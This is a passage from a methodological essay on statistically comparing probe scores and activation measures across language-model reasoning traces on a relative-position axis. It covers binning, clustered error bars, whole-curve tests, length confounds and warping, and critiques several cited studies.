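def bin_means(s, bins=20):
    T = len(s)
    groups = [[] for _ in range(bins)]
    for k in range(1, T + 1):
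        groups[(k * bins - 1) // T].append(s[k - 1])
    return [mean(g) if g else None for g in groups]
```

For token-level scores, I would be wary of plain interpolation.

Averaging within bins is the better default. Twenty bins work if nearly every response has at least 100 tokens, which puts five or more tokens in each bin. For shorter responses, ten bins or fewer are safer. Interpolation suits series that are already smooth or sparse, such as running means or one reading per paragraph, but jagged scores should be smoothed before they are interpolated.

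Before resampling, the analyst should convert logits to probabilities and compute norms, cosines and token-to-token changes. Each bin's mean should be stored with its token count, because the noise in the mean depends on that count. The analyst should also repeat the analysis with half and with twice as many bins. If a bump moves or vanishes when the number of bins changes, the binning probably created it.

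## Averaging the resampled responses and comparing groups

After binning, every response has the same number of values, so an analyst can average across responses bin by bin. The analyst can either average the responses' bin means or pool the tokens from all responses in each bin and average those. Pooling gives long responses more weight.

### Weighting

Suppose there are nine responses of 200 tokens and one of 2,000. Together they have 3,800 tokens, so pooling the tokens gives the long response 53% of the weight, while averaging within responses first gives it 10%. If the score at some position is 0.2 in the short responses and 0.8 in the long one, the pooled average is 0.52 and the average over responses is 0.26.

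The average over responses estimates the score of a randomly chosen response at this stage, while the pooled average estimates the score of a randomly chosen token from all the tokens at this stage. The pooled average is useful for someone who runs a monitor on every token and wants to know how many tokens will trigger it. Most research questions are about responses, so averaging within responses first is the better default. Interpolation does this automatically because each response supplies one value per grid point. With bins, weighting the means by their stored token counts gives the less noisy means more weight, but it is the same as pooling.

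The analyst faces a similar decision when each problem has several responses. If a model solves an easy problem nine times out of ten and a hard one one time out of ten, the easy problem supplies nine of the ten correct curves and the hard problem supplies nine of the ten incorrect curves. The difference between the groups is then largely a difference between the two problems. To avoid this, the analyst can subtract the mean incorrect curve from the mean correct curve within each problem, then average these differences over problems. This method excludes problems that the model always or never solves.

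### Error bars when responses share a problem

The usual standard error assumes independent observations, but several responses to one problem are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses the same difficulty in reading tests with several questions about one passage, and recommends clustered standard errors. The size of this correction depends on how closely the scores within a cluster are related. If the scores are all identical, the cluster counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, the standard error stays the same.

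With *m* responses to each problem, the variance of the mean is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *r* is the share of the variance that lies between problems. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found an *r* of 0.80 for one measure of how activations move during reasoning, based on 30 responses to each coding problem. With an *r* that high, five responses to each of 100 problems are worth about 119 independent responses, and an error bar that treats all 500 as independent is half as wide as it should be. Probe scores may have a different *r*, and it may change along the axis.

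A clustered bootstrap handles this without a formula. For a set of 100 problems, it draws 100 at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each problem drawn, and recomputes the whole average curve. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the curves at each position gives the standard error there.

The right unit to resample depends on whether the conclusions should extend to new problems. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the decision to cluster depends on how researchers drew the sample or designed the experiment, and that correlated outcomes alone are not enough to decide it. Someone who wants to generalize to new problems should resample problems, keeping any translations of the same problem together. Someone interested only in the problems at hand can resample responses within each problem.

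More responses per problem cannot make up for a small number of problems. Vilas and colleagues generated five traces for each of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition, which makes 150 traces but only 30 units to resample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against normal-approximation intervals, including the clustered version, with fewer than a few hundred data points. A bootstrap over 30 problems is also unreliable, because it can only recombine those 30.

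### Testing a whole curve

If an analyst tests 20 independent bins separately, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Neighbouring bins usually have related values, which lowers this figure. However, a single random fluctuation can then push several adjacent bins past the threshold together, so five significant bins in a row are weaker evidence than five independent results.

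One solution is a confidence band wide enough to contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Its width depends on each bootstrap curve's largest distance from the observed curve, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest distances, *c*, replaces the usual 1.96. It would be about 3.0 for 20 independent bins and is smaller for correlated bins. In the function below, each row of `D` is one problem's mean correct curve minus its mean incorrect curve.

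```python
import numpy as np

def gap_band(D, draws=5000, seed=0):     # D: problems x positions
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    n = len(D)
    gap = D.mean(axis=0)
    boot = np.array([D[rng.integers(0, n, n)].mean(axis=0)
                     for _ in range(draws)])
    se = boot.std(axis=0)
    c = np.quantile(np.max(np.abs(boot - gap) / se, axis=1), 0.95)
    return gap, gap - c * se, gap + c * se
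```

The other solution is a permutation test over the entire curve. Neuroscientists often use a version that groups neighbouring effects, as *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* explains. *Sustained posterior negativity (SPN) elicited by brief (20 ms) symmetrical stimuli*, a study of electrical activity recorded from the scalp, is one example. The researchers averaged each participant's trials by condition and tested the difference between conditions at every electrode and time point. They joined neighbouring points with *p* below 0.05 into clusters and summed the test statistics in each. To see how large a cluster chance alone produces, they then swapped the condition labels within participants 5,000 times and recorded the largest cluster sum each time.

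When comparing responses, the analyst treats each problem as a participant. The analyst shuffles the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the responses to each problem, keeping the number of each, and recomputes the largest cluster. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that produce a cluster at least as large as the observed one. Because each response's curve stays intact, the shuffled data have the same correlations between neighbouring positions as the real data.

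A significant result means that the groups differ somewhere along the curve, but it doesn't establish that they differ "between 40% and 60%", even if the largest cluster lies there. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* warns against such statements because the test doesn't evaluate the cluster's location. To support a claim about location, one can report where the band excludes zero.

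An analyst who chooses a stretch of the curve before seeing the data can test that stretch alone. Whole-curve tests and single-number tests are special cases of testing a region, and choosing a smaller region can increase the power to detect an effect (Pataky, Robinson and Vanrenterghem, 2016, *Region-of-interest analyses of one-dimensional biomechanical trajectories*).

### A group difference made by length

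The band and the permutation test only rule out chance. They will also flag a difference that exists because one group's responses are longer.

Suppose the probe score jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at token 150 in every response, correct or incorrect. If correct responses have 500 tokens and incorrect ones have 1,500, the jump comes at 30% in correct responses and at 10% in incorrect ones. Between those positions the curves are 0.6 apart, and a reader would conclude that the signal appears earlier when the model is about to fail. Plotted by token number, the two curves are identical up to token 500.

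Length gaps of this kind are common. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that incorrect answers from Qwen3-8B tended to have longer traces than correct ones on all three datasets it examined.

If response lengths overlap between the two groups, the analyst can compare responses of similar length. Suppose 80 of 100 correct responses have 500 tokens and the other 20 have 1,500, with the proportions reversed for 100 incorrect responses. At the 20% mark, the short responses are at token 100, before the jump, and the long ones are at token 300, after it.

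| Responses included | Correct | Incorrect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 0.68 | −0.36 |
| 500 tokens only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1,500 tokens only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both lengths, weighted equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last row gives a single comparison with the same mix of lengths in both groups. Matching lengths works whether the event occurs at a fixed token, a fixed distance from the end or a fixed share of the response, because all three axes align the same tokens when responses are equally long. Switching to token counts is less general. If the jump really came at 30% of every response, counting tokens would put it at token 150 in one group and token 450 in the other, creating a false difference.

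Real responses vary in length even within a stratum (a group of responses of similar length). In a stratum from 500 to 1,000 tokens, a jump at token 150 can fall anywhere from 30% to 15% of the way through, and the correct responses will probably be among the shorter ones. An alternative is to pair each correct response with an incorrect response to the same problem whose length is within 10%. The jump then comes at 30% in a 500-token response and at 27% in its 550-token partner. Strict matching leaves fewer pairs, or none if the correct and incorrect responses don't overlap in length.

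Regression keeps more of the data. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares text features, such as the frequency of hedging words, between correct and incorrect traces while controlling for the logarithm of trace length, the model and the problem. On one of two task sets, correct traces had 0.44 fewer hedges per 1,000 characters (standard error 0.13). On the other, the estimated difference was no larger than its standard error.

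An analyst could fit such a regression at every position on the percent axis. But in the example above, the score at 20% is low in responses shorter than 750 tokens and high in longer ones. A straight line in log length can only approximate that step, and the error can remain as a false difference between groups. Comparing the groups within narrow length strata does not require assuming a shape for the relation between length and score.

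Matching responses by length can also remove a real difference between the groups. If confusion makes a model both write more and answer wrongly, a correct and an incorrect response of the same length are likely to differ less in confusion than typical correct and incorrect responses do, so it is best to show both the raw and the matched comparison.

### Correct minus incorrect, layer by layer

In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) compare correct and incorrect responses on the percent axis. At each token and layer, they measure how far the activation has moved from the previous token (the time-wise change) and from the layer below (the layer-wise change). They interpolate both measures linearly to relative positions, average them separately over correct and incorrect responses, and plot the difference between the averages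 for every layer and position. They use maths problems with whole-number answers and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects.

In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, the time-wise and layer-wise changes both tended to be larger in correct responses, mainly near the end. The time-wise difference appeared in many of the higher layers, while the layer-wise difference appeared in only a few. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, the differences were small throughout. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen's difference was largest in science and engineering subjects and much smaller in subjects such as history and law. Furuya and Tanimura take this as evidence that the pattern reflects multi-step reasoning rather than recall.

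Furuya and Tanimura describe no control for response length in these plots, and length could produce a late difference between the groups. Suppose that activations move more during the last 200 tokens of every response, correct or not. Those tokens make up the last 10% of a 2,000-token correct response but only the last 2.5% of an 8,000-token incorrect one. The correct group would then show larger changes from 90% to 97.5%. The cap of 16,384 tokens could also produce a late difference, because a response that hits it may never reach its final answer. Furuya and Tanimura do not mention excluding such responses.

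They do address length for StALT, a single number that averages the time-wise change over the whole response, giving more weight to the layers with the largest layer-wise change. They tested it as a predictor of correctness on five sets of questions, alongside a rule that favours shorter responses. For three larger Qwen3 models, StALT had the higher AUC in 9 of 15 comparisons, tied in 4 and had the lower AUC in 2. For the other two reasoning models, the length rule had the higher AUC on all five sets.

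The length rule also did better on the science and engineering subjects of MMLU-Pro (AUCs of 0.73 to 0.78 for the three Qwen3 models) than on the other subjects (0.68 to 0.69). Length and the activation gap vary in the same direction across subjects, which weakens the case that the subject pattern reflects reasoning itself.

Among Qwen3-4B's responses to 500 maths problems, StALT still predicted correctness when the responses were of similar length. This is the strongest evidence that more than length is involved, but it comes from one model on one dataset, and Furuya and Tanimura call their length groups coarse. StALT also has no position axis, so the result cannot confirm that the difference arises late. Repeating the plots within narrow length ranges would test that directly.

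Another of their experiments shows how the mix of groups can move an average. When they put worked solutions in Qwen3-4B's prompt, StALT fell among both correct and incorrect responses. But with the full solution, the overall mean returned almost to its original level, because more of the responses were correct and correct responses have higher StALT. An average percent-axis curve can rise for the same reason.

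### Removing length from trajectory statistics

Gjølbye and colleagues focused their analysis on length. They compared six reasoning models with matched models without reasoning training, on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models and recorded activations at every tenth token in five layers.

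Their main measure, directness, treats the activations as points on a path:

directness = distance from first to last point / total length of the path

A straight path has a directness of 1. Longer paths tend to have lower directness even if nothing about the movement changes. In a random walk, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the path length grows in proportion to the number of steps, so directness is roughly 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Harder problems produce longer traces, so they would look less direct for this reason alone.

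To remove this effect, Gjølbye and colleagues averaged directness over the responses to each problem, fitted a straight line against the logarithm of mean length, and correlated what was left with difficulty. For reasoning models on programming problems, the median rank correlation went from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder problems had less direct paths overall, but more direct paths than expected for their length. In the matched models, the corrected median was −0.04. The difference between reasoning and matched models was smaller in mathematics (+0.05 against −0.11) and almost absent in satisfiability (+0.26 against +0.24).

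The size of the corrected effect depends on the method. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning and matched models on programming problems remained after all four corrections they tried. However, the directness results from length-binned matching, the method closest to the strata above, had a rank correlation of −0.62 with those from the main correction. They describe a second measure, the unevenness of the path's bends, as more stable, but its median correlation with difficulty on programming problems ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across methods. The sign reversal is good evidence that raw directness misleads, but the value of +0.41 is less certain.

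The lesson for percent-axis comparisons is to report results with and without a length correction and to try more than one correction. But length distorts these comparisons in a different way. Directness falls as a path gets more steps, whereas the average change per token, which Furuya and Tanimura plot, need not depend on the number of tokens. Length instead changes where an event falls on the percent axis. Regressing a whole-trace statistic on length can't reveal or undo that shift, so the sign reversal neither confirms nor refutes the late difference that Furuya and Tanimura found.

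Gjølbye and colleagues come closest to a percent-axis analysis. They regressed length out of both the activations and the difficulty values, then trained probes to predict difficulty at ten evenly spaced positions in each trace. At the best layer and position, the probes explained 22 to 37% of the variation in difficulty for reasoning models on programming problems. Activations at matched positions can therefore carry information about difficulty that a linear length correction does not remove. The analysis does not show whether correct and incorrect responses differ at matched percentages, or whether events occur at a fixed token position or a fixed percentage of the trace. They have published their traces and sampled activations, indexed by token position, so other researchers could test both.

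## What uniform stretching assumes about the pace of reasoning

The percent axis treats the halfway point of every text as the same point in the work, so a text's length can change where an event falls on the axis. The averages mean what they seem to mean only if this assumption holds. Statisticians who study curves have a standard way of writing it down.

### A shared curve and a warp for each response

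*Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes clock time from system time, which measures how far a process has progressed. In clock time, girls reach puberty at different ages, 11.7 years on average, but in system time they all reach it at the same age. A function called a warp relates each girl's system time to clock time.

For a response, the clock is the normalized position *u*. System time is a shared time that also runs from 0 to 1, defined so that all responses reach the same stage at the same value. The model is then

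*y*ᵢ(*u*) = *m*(*g*ᵢ(*u*)) + *e*ᵢ(*u*)

where *y*ᵢ is the score in response *i*, *m* is a curve common to all responses, and *e*ᵢ is noise. The warp *g*ᵢ converts a position in the response into shared time. It starts at 0, ends at 1 and never runs backwards. (Marron and colleagues write their warps in the opposite direction, from system time to clock time.)

The percent axis uses the identity warp, *g*ᵢ(*u*) = *u*, for every response, which stretches shared time by the response's length in tokens, *T*. Each stage of reasoning must therefore take the same share of every response. If setting up the problem takes 10% of shared time, solving it 60% and checking 30%, a 200-token response must spend 20, 120 and 60 tokens on these stages, and a 2,000-token response 200, 1,200 and 600.

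Progress within a response can still be as uneven as you like. A model could get nowhere for 80% of the text and then solve the problem in a few lines, and the percent axis would work perfectly well if every response did the same. Small departures from the identity also do little harm where the shared curve is flat, because the error in the score is roughly

slope of *m* at *u* × (*g*ᵢ(*u*) − *u*)

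If *m* rises by 0.01 per percentage point, a response that is 10 points ahead of the shared timetable scores 0.1 too high.

An analyst often cannot tell from scores alone whether the warps are identities. Marron and colleagues give the example of straight lines with equal slopes and different heights. Shifts in timing could fully explain the gaps between them, and so could differences in level. Probe scores have the same ambiguity. If two scores both rise by 0.006 per percentage point and one is always 0.12 below the other, the lower-scoring response may be 20 points behind, or the property may be weaker in it. To decide between the two explanations, an analyst needs outside knowledge of what the model is doing at each point.

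### Restating, backtracking and checking

Many reasoning models begin by restating the question. A 60-token restatement fills 30% of a 200-token response and 3% of a 2,000-token one. At the 10% mark, the short response is on token 20, a third of the way through the restatement, while the long one is on token 200 and has been working on the problem for 140 tokens. Aligning the long response to the short one requires a warp that moves 3% to 30% and compresses the remaining 97 points evenly into 70. Uniform stretching uses the identity instead, which misplaces the long response by 27 points at the 3% mark and 14 points at the halfway mark.

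The distortion depends on how much response lengths vary. If all responses had between 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, the restatement would end at 4% in the shortest and 3% in the longest, a difference too small to matter.

Backtracking is harder to correct for. If one response has 100 tokens of set-up, 800 of solution and 100 of conclusion, and another is the same except for an abandoned 1,000-token attempt after the set-up, the working solution runs from 10 to 90% of the first response and from 55 to 95% of the second. No warp can align the abandoned attempt with the first response, which contains nothing that corresponds to it. One could hold shared time constant during those 1,000 tokens, but the model would then predict a constant score over text in which the score may have changed a lot.

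A warp changes when values occur but not their order. If the shared curve only rises, every warped copy also only rises, apart from noise. So no warp of such a curve fits a response whose score climbs to 0.8 on a wrong approach, falls to 0.3 and climbs again.

Another difficulty is that checking after the answer moves the answer earlier on the percent-of-completion axis. For example, two responses might reach the answer at token 400, but one ends at token 500 and the other continues checking until token 2,000. The answer then falls at 80% in the first and 20% in the second, even though the two may be identical up to that point.

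### The case for relative position

These examples do not show that another simple axis is better. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* that counting steps is worse, because the second step may be setup in one solution and the main calculation in another. They therefore compare steps at the same relative phase, and only between responses to the same question.

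They sampled 32 responses to each question from four models, on school maths problems (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500) and logic puzzles from the BBH collection. They located steps by markers such as "Step 1" or "First" and averaged the activations of the four tokens before the next marker. Step *j* of *L* then goes to phase

1 + round((*j* − 1)(*K* − 1)/(*L* − 1))

where *K* is the most common number of steps in the training responses. With *K* = 5, a three-step response fills phases 1, 3 and 5, and a ten-step response puts two steps in each phase. This is a percent axis that counts steps instead of tokens. It copes well with the restatement, which is one step whatever the length of the response, but an abandoned attempt with five steps of its own still pushes everything after it to the right.

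The reason given for holding the question fixed is convincing. A linear probe at 15% of the response, trained to predict whether the final answer would be correct, reached average AUCs of 0.66 to 0.72 on the three benchmarks when it compared responses to different questions. The averages fell to between 0.51 and 0.55 when it compared responses to the same question, so most of the probe's early signal was about the question.

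The evidence for relative phase itself is weaker. He et al. measured how well activations cluster by step or phase, using normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the labels and 1 if they match exactly. The score was 0.36 for step numbers, computed across different questions, and 0.53 for phases, computed within single questions. Fixing the question could account for the whole improvement. Ruling this out would require the score for step numbers within single questions.

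He and colleagues also trained two simple probes on the same kind of data, one on the third step and one on the step 80% of the way through. The 80% probe ranked responses to the same question better in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, with a mean AUC of 0.64 against 0.57. But in a ten-step response, the 80% probe uses the eighth step, which is much closer to the answer than the third. Since their results show that later phases separate correct from incorrect responses better, the 80% probe may do better because it uses a later step. A fairer comparison would use a fixed step number that falls, on average, 80% of the way through.

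Their full method did even better, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.94, but it used only the last phase for this comparison. That phase includes every response's last step, and counting back from the end would have matched the same steps. The result therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the middle phases correspond across responses.

He and colleagues then steered a Llama model by adding a learned direction to its activations in each phase. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 84.6%. Steering only in the first phase raised it to 83.3%, and on the other two benchmarks it was as accurate as steering in all phases. The directions affect the output, but matching the later phases adds little.

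Relative position also appears in training methods. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ERPO*, start from a common method called GRPO, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and every token in a response gets the same credit for the result. They adjust this credit with a signal for each token: how much more likely the model in training makes that token than a frozen reference model does. To judge whether a signal is high, they compare it only with signals in the same relative-position bucket:

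adjusted signal = (signal − bucket mean)/bucket standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from eight responses to the same prompt. Yu and colleagues describe tokens in the same bucket as being at the same stage of reasoning, and justify the buckets by saying that models tend to plan first, then derive, then check.

ERPO raised average accuracy on four maths benchmarks over GRPO, from 8.8 to 9.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 12.2 to 14.1% at 3 billion and from 19.4 to 20.7% at 7 billion. ERPO also gives more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain, and Yu and colleagues report no run that removes only the buckets. Even that run would not show how closely the stages match, because subtracting the bucket mean removes any average trend along the response and could help training when they match only loosely. I take ERPO as a sign that the approximation is good enough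 to use in training for responses of at most 2,048 tokens to the same prompt, but it doesn't support the approximation across different problems.

### How uneven individual traces are

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look more closely at single responses. They cut a reasoning trace at regular intervals, had the model complete it 128 times from each cut, and recorded the share of completions with the correct answer. They call this share the potential. Xu and colleagues estimated the same chance of success at the ends of paragraphs.

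The table gives their results for AIME-2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. It covers only traces that ended in a correct answer, on problems the model does not always solve. The last two models have reasoning training. The definitions assume 20 equal chunks.

| Model | No fall of more than 10 points between neighbouring points | Fall of at least 30 points | Rise of at least 40 points in one chunk, before the last two | Still below 5% at the second-to-last point |
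|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15% | 33% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to minimize a quantity that depends on the sides of a box. Its potential dropped sharply when it tried an inequality too weak for the problem. The potential recovered when the model inferred that two of the sides had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation.

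The first column probably makes the traces look less steady than they are. With 128 completions, an estimated potential near 50% has a standard error of about 4.4 points. If the true potential stayed at 50% throughout, chance alone would produce at least one fall of more than 10 points in over half of traces. Noise of this size almost never produces falls of 30 points, so the second column is safer evidence that backtracking is common. Bachmann and colleagues also say that reasoning models tend to be more erratic. Their table gives mixed support for this, since both Llama models have as few steady traces as Qwen3-0.6B and fewer than Qwen3-32B.

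Uniform stretching can line up sudden jumps only if they come at the same percentage in every trace, but their timing varies. In 62% of Qwen2.5-7B's traces, the potential had a large rise before the last two chunks, while in 14% it was still below 5% at the second-to-last point. In most of the latter, the model seems to have guessed, and nearly all of the increase came at the very end. Uniform stretching cannot align a trace solved in the middle with one solved in the last few lines.

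The average hides this. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the mean potential of traces that end correctly can only rise or stay level from one token to the next. A small example explains why single traces may still fall. Imagine a model with a 50% chance of success that is about to write either A or B. It writes A in 80% of the runs that will succeed and in 20% of those that will fail. After A, its chance of success is 80%, and after B it is 20%. Among the successful runs, the mean is then

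0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

so the mean has risen from 0.5 to 0.68, although one successful run in five has just dropped to 0.2. Bachmann and colleagues describe their erratic traces as going against the theorem, but a theorem about the mean allows them. It also concerns means at equal token counts. On a percent axis, the place where one cuts the trace depends on how long it will turn out to be, and the proof no longer applies.

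These results are limited evidence about activations. The potential measures how often a model succeeds from a given text, and a probe's readings for some other property may change at a more regular pace. The table also pools the 30 problems, so it doesn't show how much two responses to the same problem differ. Results also vary by task. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, 42 to 73% of traces were steady by the same definition.

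### A position that depends on the future

The checking example showed that text written after an event can move the event along the axis. For a prefix of *k* tokens (the part of the trace written so far) with *r* tokens still to come,

*u* = *k*/(*k* + *r*)

In that example, *r* was 100 in one response and 1,600 in the other. If both continue the same 400-token prefix, the percent axis places the activation at the end of that prefix at 80% in the first response and 20% in the second.

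Even when the odds of each continuation are known, the position depends on how progress is defined. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues define it as *k*/(*k* + mean *r*), where mean *r* is the expected remaining length. If both continuations in the example are equally likely, the mean remaining length is 850 tokens and progress is 32%. Averaging the two actual positions gives 50%, which is also a reasonable measure of how far the model has got.

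The final length of a response isn't available to a live monitor, so a rule such as "raise an alarm if the score passes 0.7 in the last fifth of the response" works only on stored responses.

Aligning responses by their ends can also create a pattern. For example, a model's confidence score might wander with no tendency to rise, and the model might stop writing the first time the score passes 0.9. The score then stays below 0.9 until the end of every response, where it rises above 0.9. On the percent axis, confidence seems to build towards the answer, but only because the axis lines up the moments when the model stopped.

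Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested how much a prefix's position depends in practice on what comes after it. For each of three models, they took 500 reasoning traces on maths problems, cut each trace in six places, and had the model continue eight times from every cut, which gave 3,000 prefixes and 24,000 continuations per model. They then computed the position of each prefix under each of its continuations and measured how far these positions lay from their mean.

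The mean absolute deviation was 6.5 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B, 5.9 for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. So for these models and problems, random variation in how a response continues usually shifts a prefix's position by less than one tenth of the axis.

Part of this stability is arithmetic. A small relative change in the remaining length changes the position *u* by about *u*(1 − *u*) times as much. That factor is at most a quarter and goes to zero at both ends, so the position is more predictable than the number of tokens still to come. If the cuts were spread evenly along the traces, a deviation of 0.065 would mean that the remaining length typically differed from its average by 35 to 40%. For Qwen3-4B the figure would be around 15%.

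### Reading the position from activations

If reasoning did follow a shared timetable, the activations at 40% of one trace should resemble those at 40% of another, and a probe should be able to tell the position from a single activation. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tried this with the ten-bucket probes described earlier. They collected one trace per model for each of about 25,000 maths questions, trained on traces of up to 16,000 tokens and kept the longer ones for a separate test. These are the results for probes in the middle of each model, with the error measured in buckets of 10 percentage points:

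| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Mean error | Accuracy, longer traces | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 1.57 | 13.1% | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 1.43 | 25.2% | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 1.09 | 21.2% | 2.02 |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, and always choosing the fifth bucket gives a mean error of 2.5. The DeepScaleR probe had a larger mean error than that on long traces. Also giving the probes activations from the end of the question did not consistently help.

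A probe can reach 30% accuracy with very little information about the middle of a trace. If it identified only the first and last tenths and predicted the fifth bucket everywhere else, it would be right 30% of the time, with a mean error of 1.6 buckets. Openings and endings are easy to recognize by their wording, and the real probes were most confident there. The real probes do seem to detect more than this, because their average estimates follow the true position closely along the whole trace, including within groups of traces of similar length. But individual estimates can still vary widely around an accurate average.

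Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also checked how far the token count alone would get, by dividing it by the mean length of completed traces. On benchmark problems, with traces of up to 16,000 tokens, this simple calculation missed Qwen3-0.6B's true position by 23.7 percentage points on average. The best of six probes missed by 19.2. On DeepScaleR's longer traces, the best probe and the calculation were practically equal, at 32.0 and 31.7 points, though only 36 such traces were available. The probes sometimes add something to the token count, then, but not a great deal. (The comparison slightly favours the calculation, which uses the lengths of the very traces it is tested on.)

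They also fine-tuned the models to write estimates of their own progress as they reasoned. In the version that hid some earlier estimates during training, the mean error on maths benchmarks was 0.162 for Qwen3-4B and 0.218 for DeepScaleR. Dividing the token count by the mean length of traces on the same dataset gave an error of 0.238 for both. For Qwen3-0.6B, this calculation was more accurate than the model, with an error of 0.226 against 0.281. Even for Qwen3-4B, much of the accuracy came from consistency with earlier estimates, since scaling its previous estimate in proportion to the token count gave an error of 0.168.

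On a set of logic and spatial puzzles outside mathematics, the calculation was far more accurate than the same fine-tuned models. With each task's median length, its error was between 0.009 and 0.061, compared with 0.157 to 0.256 for the models. Errors as small as 0.009 mean that nearly all the traces had the same length. The models solved almost none of these puzzles, so I suspect many traces ran into the token limit, which would make position easy to predict whatever the pace of reasoning.

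Even a perfect position probe would not establish a shared pace. The probe can use any part of the activation that correlates with *k*/*T*, such as an estimate of the remaining length, while the property being studied develops at a different pace in each response. For example, the answer might become readable at 20% on one problem and at 80% on another, even if every activation revealed exactly how much text remained. A failed probe would be more informative, because if the activations followed a shared curve that kept changing along the response, with little noise, a probe should predict position easily.

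The small deviations between continuations do not establish a shared pace either. All eight continuations start from the same text, so they share the problem and everything the model has tried so far. The deviations also depend only on how much text is left, not on what the model does in it. Two problems could each have continuations of identical length, and so zero deviation, even if the model solves one early and spends the rest of the trace checking but solves the other just before it stops.

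## How averaging smears events at different relative positions

If a model solves one problem 20% of the way through its reasoning and another 80% of the way through, the percent axis leaves the two solutions far apart, and averaging the activations blurs them. The more widely the positions vary across responses, the more averaging blurs them.

### Sudden jumps and a gradual average

Imagine a probe score that starts at 0 in every response and jumps to 1 from one token to the next, at a relative position *c*ᵢ that differs between responses. At position *u*, a response contributes 1 if it has already jumped and 0 if it hasn't, so

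average at *u* = share of responses with *c*ᵢ ≤ *u*

The average curve is the cumulative distribution of the jump positions. If five responses have activations that jump from 0 to 1 at 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80% of completion, the average is 0.2 at 30%, 0.6 at 55% and 0.8 at 70%.

With hundreds of responses, these small steps merge into a smooth curve. If the jump positions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the average reaches 0.1 at 31% and 0.9 at 69%. The average therefore rises over 38 points of the axis (2.56 standard deviations), or about 770 tokens of a 2,000-token response, although the activation in each response jumps within a single token.

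The slope of this average is the density of jump positions. Near the middle, about 2.7% of the responses jump within each percentage point. The average is therefore steep where many responses jump, and its slope doesn't show how fast any one response changes.

### Gradual responses with the same average

The average would be exactly the same if every score climbed along one smooth curve, from 0.1 at 31% to 0.9 at 69%, instead of jumping.

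Many mixtures of the two cases also give this average. Let each response rise along a normal cumulative curve with standard deviation *b*, so that it takes 2.56*b* points to get from 0.1 to 0.9, and let the midpoints of these rises scatter with standard deviation *s*. If the scatter is also normal and unrelated to the width of the rises, the average follows a normal cumulative curve with standard deviation

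√(*s*² + *b*²)

| Scatter of the midpoints (*s*) | Width of each rise (*b*) | Climb from 0.1 to 0.9 in one response | Same climb in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0 | one token | 38 points |
| 12 points | 9 points | 23 points | 38 points |
| 9 points | 12 points | 31 points | 38 points |
| 0 | 15 points | 38 points | 38 points |

The individual responses in the first and last rows are very different. At the 50% mark, half of the jumping responses score 0 and half score 1, while all the gradual ones score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so a plot of the average alone doesn't show this difference.

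A steep average is more informative than a gradual one, because neither *s* nor *b* can be larger than the combined width. If the average climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 within 5 points, the typical response must also climb within 5 points, and the midpoints can scatter by no more than about 2 points. This holds only if each response rises once and stays up.

### Brief peaks lose height as well

After a jump, the activation in a response stays at its new level, so the average eventually reaches that level too. But a brief peak ends in some responses before it begins in others, so the average never reaches the peak's full height.

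If a bell-shaped peak has a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 points, and its position varies across responses with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same formula gives the averaged peak a standard deviation of √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2 points. That is about five times the original width. Averaging doesn't change the area under the peak (unless the peak runs off the end of the axis), so the height drops to about one fifth.

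Much less scatter still lowers the peak substantially. Scatter of 2 points, equal to the peak's width, reduces its height to 0.71, and scatter of 5 points reduces it to 0.37.

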